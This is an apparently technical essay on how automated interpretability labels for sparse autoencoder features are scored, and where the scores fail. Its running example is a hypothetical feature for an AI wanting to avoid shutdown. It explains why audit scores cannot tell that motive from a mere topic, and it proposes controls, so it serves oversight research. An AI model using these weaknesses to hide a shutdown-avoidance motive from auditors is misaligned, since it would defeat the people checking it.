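Suppose F's activations on the words "please don't switch me off" are (0, 0, 8, 2, 0), counting each word as one token, and the scorer predicts (0, 0, 9, 0, 0). The averages are 2 and 1.8, so the deviations are (−2, −2, 6, 0, −2) and (−1.8, −1.8, 7.2, −1.8, −1.8). The pairwise products of the deviations sum to 54, and their squares sum to 48 and 64.8, respectively. The correlation is 54/√(48 × 64.8), or about 0.97.

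Simulation scoring penalizes errors in where a feature fires much more than errors in how strongly it fires. The scorer missed the weak activation on "me", but this barely lowered its score. If it had put the 9 on "me" instead of "switch", one word away, the products would have added up to zero, giving a score of zero. A prediction of (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) would still have scored 0.97, because correlation ignores scale.

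The choice of passages also affects the score. In *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes on OpenAI's method, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) point out that neurons fire too rarely for a random sample of text to be representative. OpenAI therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts. Even on this mixture, the labels for neurons in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL averaged only 0.147. OpenAI used the correlation as a proxy for a test that takes more compute, in which it replaced the model's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the output changed.

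Mixing in so many top-activating excerpts favours broad labels. EleutherAI gives the example of a "don't stop" unit labelled "the word stop". A scorer using that label would predict that the unit fires on every "stop" and still get a high correlation, because the excerpts contain few cases of "stop" on which the unit is inactive. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons fired on all the texts that fitted OpenAI's labels, and only on those. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates.

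Simulation is also expensive, since the scorer has to predict an activation for every token. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each would cost $3,600 with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, if it handled each passage in a single pass. Doing so requires the scorer's probabilities for tokens in the prompt, which the providers of the leading closed models didn't make available. Predicting one token at a time would cost $18,700 with Llama and $219,100 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

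### Detection

In detection, the scorer reads the label and a few unmarked passages, and answers 1 or 0 for each passage. Some of the passages activate the feature, and the rest are drawn at random from text in the corpus where it is inactive. For F, the scorer might answer 1 for a scene in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew, and 0 for a recipe and a match report.

The score is usually balanced accuracy:

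balanced accuracy = ½ × (TP/P + TN/N)

P is the number of activating passages, and TP is how many of them the scorer accepts. N is the number of non-activating passages, and TN is how many of them it rejects. EleutherAI needed balanced accuracy because its 2024 tests used 50 activating passages and only 20 random ones. A scorer that accepted everything would have been right on 50 of the 70, or 71%, but its balanced accuracy would have been 0.5, the same as guessing. Paulo and colleagues later used 100 of each, taking ten activating passages from each tenth of the activation range.

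Some papers use "detection score" for a different metric. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, for instance, reports detection scores as AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the scorer ranks a random activating passage above a random non-activating one. Chance is 0.5 for both metrics, so they are easy to confuse.

Because the scorer returns a single digit per passage, detection costs about $588 per 100,000 features with Llama 70B. It catches labels that name the wrong subject and labels so vague that they fit ordinary text. If the test includes weaker activations, it also catches labels that describe only the strongest ones. It can't show whether a label picks out the right words, since a scorer can accept the passage about the ship's computer without identifying which word made F fire.

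The scorer may also read the label too loosely. The detection prompt that Paulo and colleagues used includes a worked example with a label about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". The sample answer accepts a passage about a tight end and rejects one about a defensive end, but it also accepts one that mentions only a tackle and a guard. A scorer that follows this example may not require a passage to match the specific part of a label, which in F's label is the wish.

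### Fuzzing

Fuzzing marks tokens in the passages, and the scorer judges whether every marked token fits the label. The score is again balanced accuracy. In the correct items, the marked tokens are those where the feature fires. There are two ways to make the incorrect items, and they test different things.

In 2024, EleutherAI took passages that activated the feature and moved the marks to randomly chosen tokens on which it was inactive. For F, an incorrect item might be the scene with the ship's computer, with "crew" marked instead of "switch it off". The subject stays the same and only the position of the marks is wrong, so the scorer has to identify which words the label covers. EleutherAI's scorers failed almost completely on these items, perhaps because the task was too hard for them.

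According to Neuronpedia, the incorrect items in its fuzzing scores are passages that don't activate the feature at all, with random tokens marked. If such a passage is about gardening and the label isn't, the scorer can reject it without considering the marks. The marks alone can also reveal which items are incorrect. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes a rule that doesn't use the label and scores 0.979 on stored fuzzing items, compared with 0.838 for the language-model scorers.

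Fuzzing costs slightly more than detection, about $676 per 100,000 features, and catches different errors. Paulo and colleagues examined a feature whose label described verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer could identify a marked "is" as such a verb. It scored 0.43 on detection, below chance. Linking verbs appear in all sorts of sentences, and the label didn't specify which of them would activate the feature.

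Fuzzing is easier than simulation because the scorer is given text that is already marked. A label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could distinguish a marked link from other marked text, but couldn't predict which part of the link would activate the feature.

A label that names a motive may be at a disadvantage here. If F fires on "switch it off" in the sentence about the ship's computer, these words describe the shutdown, while "begged" conveys the wish to avoid it. The fuzzing prompt instructs the scorer to accept an item only if every marked token is representative of the label. A strict scorer could therefore reject the marks under the label "the AI wants to avoid being shut down" and accept them under a label about switching machines off. The second label would then score higher because of which words were marked,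 even if F fired only when the wish was present.

### How the scores compare

Paulo and colleagues moved away from simulation partly because of its cost. With the same scorer, detection and fuzzing were at least five times cheaper than the fast form of simulation and about 30 times cheaper than the slow one. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* puts the saving at about 150-fold, which agrees with EleutherAI's estimate of $1,300 instead of roughly $200,000 for 1.5 million GPT-2 features. But much of that saving comes from using a cheaper model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same job would have cost $8,500, a saving of about 24-fold.

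They also disagreed with the premise behind simulation about what a label is for. An SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so most of the variation in its activations is the difference between firing and not firing. A label that predicts this difference accounts for most of the variation, even if it doesn't indicate how strongly the feature fires. Researchers usually run simulation mainly on activating passages, which make up less than 0.01% of the relevant text for an SAE feature, so it hardly tests whether the label excludes the rest.

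The same paper introduced two cheaper scores. In surprisal scoring, a language model reads a passage once after the label and once after a stock description, "Various unrelated sentences". The difference in the passage's log-probability measures how much the label helps the model predict the text. This difference should be larger for activating passages than for others, and the score is the AUC for telling them apart. Embedding scoring turns the label and the passages into vectors with a small embedding model of 400 million parameters, and uses the similarity between the label and each passage in place of the log-probability difference. It costs about $50 per 100,000 features but is weak on labels about grammar. A label about conjunctions and logical operators scored 0.73 on simulation, where the scorer correctly picked out "plus" in sentences about construction costs and potato bread. The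 same label scored 0.43 on embedding, since a sentence about potato bread doesn't resemble a description of conjunctions.

Paulo and colleagues computed all five scores for 800 labels of Gemma 2 9B features and compared the resulting rankings. Fuzzing correlated well with simulation (a rank correlation of 0.75) and detection (0.73), while detection and simulation correlated less with each other (0.44). Surprisal and embedding correlated strongly with each other (0.79) but only weakly with simulation (0.15 and 0.28, respectively). Plausibly, the scores range from testing which token a feature fires on to testing what kind of passage it fires in, with simulation at one end, surprisal and embedding at the other, and detection and fuzzing in between.

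People then rated 81 labels against about 700 passages, on a four-point scale from "not related to the text" to a full description of the tokens' activation. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection, 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding. This is fair support for the methods that take less compute, since fuzzing did better than simulation, the test it was meant to replace. But the top rating on the scale is close to what the scorer has to judge in fuzzing, which may have raised fuzzing's correlation. The raters also judged how well a label suited a passage without considering whether another label would have suited it better.

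Scores from different methods aren't directly comparable. In a subset of 100 features, the labels that Llama 70B wrote had a median simulation score of 0.29, while its labels had median scores of 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Scores also depend on the model that does the scoring. When Llama 8B replaced Llama 70B as the scorer, the median fuzzing score for the same labels dropped from 0.76 to 0.70.

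### Purity and the other FADE measures

A single score can't show in which way a label is wrong. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, therefore proposed four. One of them, faithfulness, measures whether changing a feature's activation puts more of the labelled concept into the model's output. The other three concern where the feature fires:

- **Clarity.** A language model writes new texts from the label. Clarity measures how well the feature's activations separate them from random natural passages.
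- **Responsiveness.** A language model rates natural passages, some with high activations and some with lower ones, as 0 (the concept is absent), 1 (partly expressed) or 2 (clearly expressed). Leaving out the 1s, responsiveness measures how well the activations separate the 2s from the 0s.
- **Purity.** This uses the same ratings, and measures whether the strongest activations belong to the labelled concept alone.

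Clarity and responsiveness are both |2 × AUC − 1|, which runs from 0 for no separation to 1 for perfect separation. Purity is average precision:

AP = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) × pⱼ

The sum runs through the passages from the strongest activation to the weakest. At each point j, pⱼ is the precision and rⱼ the recall when only the passages down to that point count as firing. If five passages are ranked by F's activation and the first, second and fourth fit the label, precision at those three points is 1, 1 and ¾. Recall rises by a third at each, so purity is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or about 0.92. If the second, third and fifth passages fit instead, purity is (½ + ⅔ + ⅗)/3, or about 0.59. Recall here covers only the passages in the sample, so a high purity doesn't mean that F fires on most of the texts outside it that fit the label.

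Puri and colleagues used these measures to check labels that a specially trained explainer had written for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Many labels with high simulation scores had low purity. The top tenth of labels by simulation score were only marginally better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and they were worse on purity. Selecting labels by simulation score favoured neurons that also fired strongly on unrelated text.

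Purity in turn misses labels that are too broad. One feature fired on the idiom of having something "under someone's belt", but its label was "belt". Purity and responsiveness were high because the passages that activated the feature most strongly mentioned belts. Clarity was low because texts that a language model wrote about belts didn't activate it. Low clarity was common among SAE features. For an SAE with about 16,000 features on Gemma 2 2B, the labels on Neuronpedia averaged 0.43 for clarity, 0.67 for responsiveness and 0.60 for purity. In an SAE with 65,000 features, clarity fell to 0.29, possibly because narrower features need more exact labels.

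Leaving out passages rated 1 is a problem for F because borderline scenes would show which label is correct. A scene in which engineers switch off a chatbot, and the chatbot asks whether they are sure, only partly expresses a wish to avoid shutdown, so it would probably be rated 1 and left out. Language models also agree least about this rating. When Puri and colleagues used GPT-4o as the reference, GPT-4o mini matched 93% of its 0s and 79% of its 2s, but only 45% of its 1s.

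### When a motive and its topic get the same score

F's label is "the AI wants to avoid being shut down". A rival label is "text about AI systems being switched off". This second label describes only a topic, so an auditor who read it would have no reason to worry.

Suppose a detection test uses 50 passages that activate F and 50 random ones. With the motive label, the scorer accepts 45 of the activating passages and rejects all 50 random ones, so the score is ½ × (45/50 + 50/50) = 0.95. With the topic label, it accepts the same 45, because a passage in which a machine begs its crew not to switch it off is also about a machine that someone is about to switch off. It also rejects the same 50, because recipes and match reports fit neither label, so the topic label scores 0.95 too.

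The two labels make different predictions only on certain passages, such as one in which a company retires a chatbot that has no view on the matter. If F responds to the motive, it stays inactive there, and the topic label wrongly predicts that it fires. If one passage in 10,000 is of this kind, the chance of finding any among 50 random passages is about 0.5%. Finding one would lower the topic label's score only from 0.95 to 0.94. A larger random sample doesn't help, because the expected gap between the labels' scores stays at 0.00005, half the rate at which such passages occur.

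A worse label can even score higher. Suppose 1% of the corpus fits the label "text about computers", and all 50 of F's activating passages do, including five whose excerpts end before the shutdown is mentioned. The label's expected score is then ½ × (1 + 0.99) = 0.995.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, measured how common this failure is. They paired units in vision and language models with their correct concepts, then doubled the size of each concept by adding random inputs that didn't belong to it. The inflated concept should score lower on a sound metric. Balanced accuracy dropped noticeably for only 54% of the units, and AUC for 59%. Correlation dropped noticeably for 60% on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs, the sampling that OpenAI used, and for more than 99% on a uniform random sample.

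Most of these failures occur because the concepts are rare. In the simulated part of the study, almost every metric could detect an inflated concept if the original was present in more than a tenth of the inputs. Uniform sampling solves the problem in principle but is impractical for SAE features. If F fires on one passage in 10,000, a uniform sample would need about 500,000 passages to include 50 that activate it, and the scorer would have to read them all.

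A solution that takes less compute is to choose non-activating passages that resemble the activating ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests each label against both random inactive passages and inactive passages on which a feature with a similar decoder direction fires. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, proposes a score based on pairs of texts. For a feature f and a similar feature g, the first text in each pair activates f but not g, and the second activates g but not f. The score is the share of pairs in which the scorer rates the first text as more likely to fit f's label. A label that is equally true of both features scores about 0.5, even if it does well on detection. McCann estimates that the score takes roughly 32 times as much compute as detection when it uses eight similar features and four pairs for each,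 and hasn't yet tried it with a language model.

McCann's evidence that features share labels comes from 722 features labelled by human experts, who used only 235 different labels. They labelled 101 of the features "plural nouns". These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the features come from two models and many layers, and features in different layers may well respond to the same thing. But notes on some of the "plural nouns" features mention scientific or algebraic contexts, so the shared label did leave out real differences.

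For F, a similar feature would help only if it fired on shutdowns that the machine doesn't mind, and the SAE may not have such a feature. A direct test would use pairs of passages that match in topic and differ only in whether the machine minds being shut down.

### Recall

These tests also reveal little about how many fitting texts a feature misses. In the earlier example, F fired on 100 texts in a corpus, 80 of which fitted the label, and was inactive on another 120 that fitted, so its precision was 0.80 and its recall 0.40. If the corpus contains a million texts, a detection test might use 50 on which F fired and 50 drawn at random from the 999,900 on which it was inactive. A scorer that applies the label perfectly will accept about 40 of the first 50. The random texts will include an average of 0.006 texts that fit the label, so the scorer will almost always reject all 50.

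The score is therefore about ½ × (0.80 + 1), or 0.90, and it would be the same if F's recall were 1.00. The activating half of the test estimates F's precision, because it starts from texts on which F fires and checks whether they fit the label. Estimating recall requires starting from texts that fit the label and checking whether F fires on them, and a random sample contains almost no such texts.

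Paulo and colleagues write that detection measures both precision and recall, and EleutherAI describes its scores as biased towards recall. Both use the terms as Gao and colleagues do, so their "recall" is F's precision here, and their "precision" is F's recall. EleutherAI itself called random counterexamples a weak signal for F's recall.

Tian and colleagues had a language model write new texts and tested whether features fired on them. Across 2,061 features of a million-feature SAE, the correlation between a feature's automated interpretability score and the share of new texts that activated it was only 0.24. An auditor who wants to know whether F would fire on a new case of shutdown avoidance therefore learns very little from a detection score of 0.95.

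The table compares the methods. The costs are estimates from Paulo and colleagues, which assume 100,000 features, 100 passages per feature, and Llama 70B for every method except embedding. The human ratings are from their comparison.

| Method | What the scorer does | Score | Cost | Rank correlation with human ratings | Errors it often misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts an activation for each token | Pearson correlation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 | Label too broad |
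| Detection | Accepts or rejects whole passages | Balanced accuracy or AUC | $588 | 0.59 | Wrong tokens; topic taken for motive |
| Fuzzing | Accepts or rejects marked tokens | Balanced accuracy or AUC | $676 | 0.69 | Wrong context; topic taken for motive |
| Surprisal | Gives the passage a probability, with and without the label | AUC | Not given | 0.34 | Topic taken for motive |
| Embedding | Compares label and passage as vectors | AUC | About $50 | 0.32 | Topic taken for motive |
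| Purity | Rates how clearly passages express the concept | Average precision | Not given | Not tested | Label too broad |

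## How far the prediction scores can be trusted

A detection score of 0.95 for F's label comes from a single run, with one corpus, one sample of passages, one explainer and one wording of the label. If a second run gave 0.70, nobody could tell how well the label fits. A score is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result, and valid if it measures what people take it to measure. An unreliable score can't be a valid measure of a single feature, but a reliable score isn't necessarily valid either. For example, F's motive label and its topic label might both score 0.95 on every run, and the score couldn't help anyone choose between them.

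### Repeating the measurement

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026), van der Ben and colleagues tested the reliability of simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual one. Each experiment covered up to about 250 features and changed one part of the pipeline:

- the corpus, which was the Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or code from GitHub
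- the draw, meaning which ten passages the pipeline sampled from a feature's top 100, with five draws per feature
- the explainer, which was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording, using the original label and three paraphrases of it.

They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance between features, and σ²_within is the variance of one feature's score from run to run. If these are 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, so three quarters of the variation in a list of scores comes from differences between features and a quarter from differences between runs. Van der Ben and colleagues treat 0.75 as good and anything under 0.5 as poor. An ICC estimate can fall slightly below zero if scores for the same feature vary more than scores for different features.

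Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

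Detection was the most stable score overall, mainly because it changed little with a different explainer or wording. No score reached 0.5 when the passages or the corpus changed. Fuzzing was poor in every row, although it was more stable than the other scores under new draws.

Fuzzing's ICC may be low because its scores were close to chance. They averaged only about 0.51 to 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5, while Paulo and colleagues found a median of 0.76. If almost every feature scores near 0.5, the scores hardly differ between features, which makes the ICC low. The finding is therefore clearer evidence against this version of fuzzing than against the method in general.

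Comparing labels for similarity can't show whether their scores are stable, because the same label can get very different scores. For one Pythia feature, three of five draws produced the label "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", with simulation scores of −0.01, 0.25 and 0.73. The feature's detection score was 0.65 in all five draws.

The features with the highest-scoring labels also change from one draw to another. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the top ten features in one draw with the top ten in another. Converted into counts, their Pythia results mean that two such lists shared less than one feature on average for simulation, detection and purity, and about two for fuzzing. Chance alone would give about 0.4. When only the wording changed, the detection lists shared about nine. Some of the difference between draws in detection must come from ties,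 since a test with ten activating and ten random passages can produce only a few different scores.

Some of the instability seems to come from a fault in the sampling. The average simulation score over 239 Pythia features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. If each feature's passages were an independent random sample, this average should vary by only about 0.02 between draws. The averages for Apertus rose and fell in the same order, ranging from 0.46 to −0.13, so something other than chance probably differed between the draws. A shift that affects all features equally lowers the ICC without changing which features score highest. The near-zero ICCs for simulation may therefore exaggerate how unstable individual features are, but such a shift would not explain the turnover in the top ten. The simulation also predicts one number per text instead of one per token, so the results may not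 apply to OpenAI's version.

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three SAE designs on each model. The design accounted for at most 3% of the variance that they traced to pipeline and design choices, except for detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 15%. The draw accounted for about half of this variance for simulation and over 60% for purity, while the corpus accounted for 46% to 60% for detection. The paper's main text and appendix give different percentages, but the pipeline matters more than the design in both. A new kind of SAE may therefore have a higher average score only because its corpus was easier.

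They used the same scorer throughout. *C2R* (2026), which proposes a way of training SAEs, gives some reassurance that a different scorer would have produced similar results. Its interpretability scores from GPT-5-mini correlated at 0.81 to 0.94 with those from GPT-5, depending on the training method.

### When the corpus changes the label

Low agreement between corpora can come from real differences in the text as well as from measurement error. Wikipedia contains little assembly language, so a fair test of a feature for assembly language should give different results there. Of the 300 Pythia features that van der Ben and colleagues sampled, 258 fired on the Pile and 215 on Wikipedia. But agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, where specialised features are a less likely explanation because both are general text collections.

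One Pythia feature had a label about bacterial species when labeled from the Pile and a label about computer viruses when labeled from GitHub code. Both labels had high simulation scores (0.87 and 0.79). A broader concept of infection would explain why both scored well, but a label written from either corpus alone would miss it.

One feature in Apertus got a different label on each of four corpora: headings and titles on the Pile, physical properties of objects on C4, attributed statements on Wikipedia, and assembly code on GitHub. Each label scored between 0.68 and 0.82 on simulation in its own corpus. The labels have almost nothing in common, so at most one can be a good general description of the feature, and the consistently high scores were no sign that a label was right.

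The same could happen to F. Labels about pleading robots, frozen programs and factory closures might each score well on the corpus they were written for. To find out whether one of them describes F in general, someone would have to test the same label on the other corpora. Van der Ben and colleagues wrote a new label for each corpus, so their experiment doesn't answer this.

### Scoring items without the label

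Test items can also reveal their answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (October 2026), Chen examined the fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for an SAE on GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia cut each activating passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth token in 91.3% of them. The pipeline then marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum, so the ninth token is nearly always marked.

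In the non-activating passages, the pipeline picks which positions to mark with a random number generator, but resets it to the same seed every time. The marks therefore fall on the same positions in each of these passages, and almost never on the ninth. For F, nearly every activating passage would have "switch" marked in the middle, while the middle word of a non-activating passage about gardening would be unmarked.

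A rule that accepts any item whose ninth token is marked uses neither the label nor the text. Over 1,001 runs on 500 random features, this rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had done the scoring.

The stored runs don't record which tokens had marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version of the code Neuronpedia had used. The rule's score depends on that inference. Non-activating passages have 3.6 marks on average, so if the positions were truly random, about one in five of these passages would have a mark on its ninth token. The rule's score would then fall to 0.880, and the rule would outscore the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs.

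Chen's rule avoids that uncertainty by using only the number of marks, and it scored 0.969. The pipeline marks only the stronger active tokens in activating passages, but it counts every active token when deciding how many marks to put in non-activating ones. Activating passages therefore have fewer marks, 1.9 on average.

Other pipelines have a similar problem. EleutherAI's current code marks the 25th of 32 tokens in every non-activating passage but in only 4.3% of activating ones, and a rule based on that position scored 0.978. The test's 50 activating passages also include ten that the code showed the explainer, so part of the test checks the label against text used to write it. Detection avoids the marking problem because it doesn't mark any tokens.

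It is less clear that the language models used these patterns. In the runs for 50 features, eleven activating passages had no mark in the centre, and the three scorers accepted nine, nine and ten of them. They also rejected all five non-activating passages with a central mark. Their accuracy was somewhat higher on features where the mark-counting rule did well, with rank correlations of about 0.3, but features that fire sharply might be easier for both the scorers and the rule.

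Chen trained a small scorer on Neuronpedia's stored passages, and it reached an average correlation of 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without any labels reached 0.438, which suggests that a scorer can learn patterns in the passages that help it predict activations without the label.

### Finding the passage or finding the token

Simulation scores can also be misleadingly high when the scorer predicts activations from a passage's topic alone. Suppose a test has two passages of two tokens each, and F's activations are (8, 0) in a passage about a ship's computer and (0, 0) in a recipe. A scorer that uses only the topic might predict (1, 1) and (0, 0). Its predictions would have a correlation of 0.58 with the true activations, even though they don't distinguish between tokens in the same passage.

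Chen separates these two abilities by splitting the correlation into a within-passage part and a between-passage part:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

The correlation r_w is between the true activations and the predictions after subtracting each passage's average from both, and r_b is the correlation between their passage averages. η² is the share of the variance in the true activations that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. In the example, the scorer predicts the same value throughout each passage, so the within-passage part is zero and all of the 0.58 comes from the between-passage part.

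OpenAI's test sets mix top-activating and random excerpts, so average activation varies a lot between excerpts. On 400 of its GPT-2 XL neurons, a predictor given only each excerpt's true average activation would have scored 0.288 on average, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations.

To remove the position cue, Chen cut new 64-token passages from web text at random offsets, for 49 features. Always guessing the same position then scored 0.015 at best. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. With the real labels it scored 0.331, of which 0.285 came from within passages and 0.045 from between them, so most of its success came from finding the right tokens.

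Chen also tested Jev with shuffled labels, so that it scored each feature using another feature's label. Its average score dropped to 0.013. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller scorer than the usual Llama 70B, dropped from 0.194 to 0.019. This is good evidence that real labels contain information about where features fire and that language models can use it.

Comparison with a shuffled label is a weak test of a motive label, though. If the shuffle gave F a label about shipbuilding, the topic label "text about AI systems being switched off" would outscore it as easily as the motive label would. A stricter control would replace F's label with the closest competing label, such as that topic label.

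### Whether the position cue changes the ranking

If the position cue raised every score by the same amount, the features would keep their order and could still be compared. Before running the test, Chen decided to count the cue as harmful if Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's passages followed the cue more closely than they followed Jev's scores on the new passages.

Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's passages had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the scores on the new passages and 0.51 with the cue, measured by how well a guess at the centre token does for each feature. Jev's average score was higher on Neuronpedia's passages (0.478, against 0.331), but those passages were shorter and fewer of them were random.

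This result is reassuring but fairly weak. When Chen tried the criterion on invented rankings, it consistently detected harm only if the cue made up at least 70% of the mixture. It could have missed a milder reordering, and the test covered only 49 features of one SAE.

Chen also scored 105 labels for the same 49 features to see whether the choice of passages changes which label scores best. The label that scored best on Neuronpedia's passages also scored best on the new ones for 36 features. The best label differed between two halves of the same set of passages about as often as it differed between the two sets. So about ten passages per feature are too few to determine which of two competing labels is better, which is what an auditor has to decide about F.

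### Scores for a model that has learned nothing

If a high score meant that an SAE had found concepts the language model learned, labels for an SAE trained on a model that has learned nothing should not score highly. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. They labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels with fuzzing and detection.

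In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control that gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random vector scored near chance, which suggests that the SAEs were finding individual tokens in the random models. Even random weights turn the same token into similar vectors each time, so an SAE can find a direction for a word such as "tasks", and a label that mentions the word will predict where the feature fires.

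Labels for such features could also go far beyond what the examples supported. In one randomised model, the active token in all of a feature's top examples was "Stark", from Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, but the explainer labelled the feature as being about people or entities with authority over something.

Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models that the scores did not reveal. They measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. This spread grew in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Some features in the trained models fired on many different tokens and still had labels with high scores, as expected of features that represent abstract concepts.

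Paulo and colleagues had run the opposite comparison, using random SAE directions on a trained model, and found much lower scores than for a trained SAE. The two results suggest that a high score depends more on training the SAE than on training the language model. They don't show that SAEs miss what trained models learn, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. The gap between trained and random models was also wider in the smaller models.

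A model with random weights has no concept of an AI's wishes, but it could easily have a feature for the token "shutdown" whose label scores high. One useful check on F is therefore to count how many different tokens activate it. If nearly all of its activation is on "shutdown" and "deactivate", its label should include those words.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Even on fair test items, some formulas for turning verdicts into a score can't detect certain errors. In an example from Oikarinen and colleagues, a unit fires on pictures of pets. The six test pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit fires on the dogs and the cat. They grade the label as a predictor of the unit, as Gao and colleagues do, so their precision and recall are the reverse of those used for F. The label "animal" has a recall of 1.00, because it covers everything the unit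 fires on, but a precision of 0.50, because the unit fires on only half of the animals. The label "dog" has a precision of 1.00 but a recall of 0.67, because it leaves out the cat. The correct label, "pet", scores 1.00 on both measures, so recall alone can't distinguish it from "animal", and precision alone can't distinguish it from "dog".

Intersection over union is one measure that penalises both errors. It is the number of cases that both fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of these. "Pet" scores 1.00, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.50.

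When Oikarinen and colleagues doubled the number of cases that a correct concept covered, balanced accuracy often did not fall. When they removed half of the concept's cases, it fell for 99% of units. Detection scores based on balanced accuracy are therefore much better at catching labels that are too narrow than labels that are too broad. Tests that generate new texts from a label instead favour labels that are too specific.

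Five of the 18 measures they compared passed both tests: intersection over union, F1, the area under the precision-recall curve, cosine similarity, and correlation on a uniform sample. In the earlier example, F fired on 100 texts, 200 texts fit its label, and 80 did both. Its detection score was about 0.90, but its intersection over union is 80/220, or 0.36, and its F1 is 2 × 80/(100 + 200), or 0.53. These two figures describe the match between F and its label far better than the detection score does, but calculating them requires finding all 200 texts that fit the label.

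The choice of measure also mattered for units whose correct concept was already known. Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well each measure ranked correct unit-concept pairs above incorrect ones, where a perfect score is 1. Correlation scored 0.88 on a uniform sample but only 0.66 on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs. Balanced accuracy scored 0.80.

### Minimum controls

A prediction score for a label like F's needs at least four controls:

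- **A shuffled label.** The scorer should do much worse with another feature's label. For a motive label, it should also do worse with the best available topic label.
- **The best rule that ignores the label.** The score should beat any rule based on the position of a token, the number of marks or the order of the passages. Chen proposes copying the pattern of marks from activating passages onto non-activating ones, which would reduce every rule based on marks to 0.5, but hasn't built such a test.
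- **Repeated draws.** If one draw has a given ICC, the average of n draws has a reliability of n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC). With the detection results from van der Ben and colleagues, reaching 0.75 would take 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus.
- **A second corpus.** The label should stay exactly as it was, and the new corpus should resemble the text in which someone wants to use the feature. For F, that probably means transcripts of AI agents.

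These controls are affordable for the few features that a safety report cites. At Paulo and colleagues' estimated price for detection, 40 runs of 100 passages would cost about 24 cents per feature. Most of the effort goes into finding a topic label and test passages on which its predictions differ from those of the motive label.

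## Feature splitting and absorption

Even with good controls, scoring a label doesn't test the feature itself. The feature might not exist in a larger SAE for the same model, or it might exist but fail to activate on some inputs that fit its label.

### One concept, several features

A feature in a small SAE often has several narrower counterparts in a larger SAE trained on the same activations, which is called feature splitting. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) cite an example from earlier Anthropic research. A small SAE had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger SAE had three, one firing on letters in base64, one on digits in base64, and one on base64 that encodes ordinary characters.

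Larger SAEs also find concepts that smaller ones miss. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features, and found that the larger one had 657 features whose decoder directions were unlike any in the smaller one. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction, while adding the larger SAE's other features usually made it worse because the smaller SAE then represented the same information twice.

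Suppose a small SAE has a feature F that fires on 100 texts in which an AI wants to avoid being shut down. In 50 the AI pleads, in 30 it copies itself to another server, and in 20 it delays the operator. A larger SAE might have a separate feature for each behavior, labeled "machines begging not to be switched off", "copying files to a remote server" and "asking for more time". All three labels could be accurate, but only the first mentions shutdown, because the short passages that the explainer reads may not show why the AI acted.

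An auditor who searches the larger SAE's labels for "shutdown" would find one feature, which covers half the cases. With slightly different wording, the search might find three. The number of "shutdown features" can therefore change while the model stays the same, and comparing counts between two models means little unless their SAEs have the same size and training.

Splitting does not necessarily lose information. If the auditor knows about all three features and counts a text whenever any of them fires, recall is the same as it was with F.

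### Why the general feature falls silent

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting because the general feature remains but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. A small calculation shows that these gaps result from the sparsity penalty.

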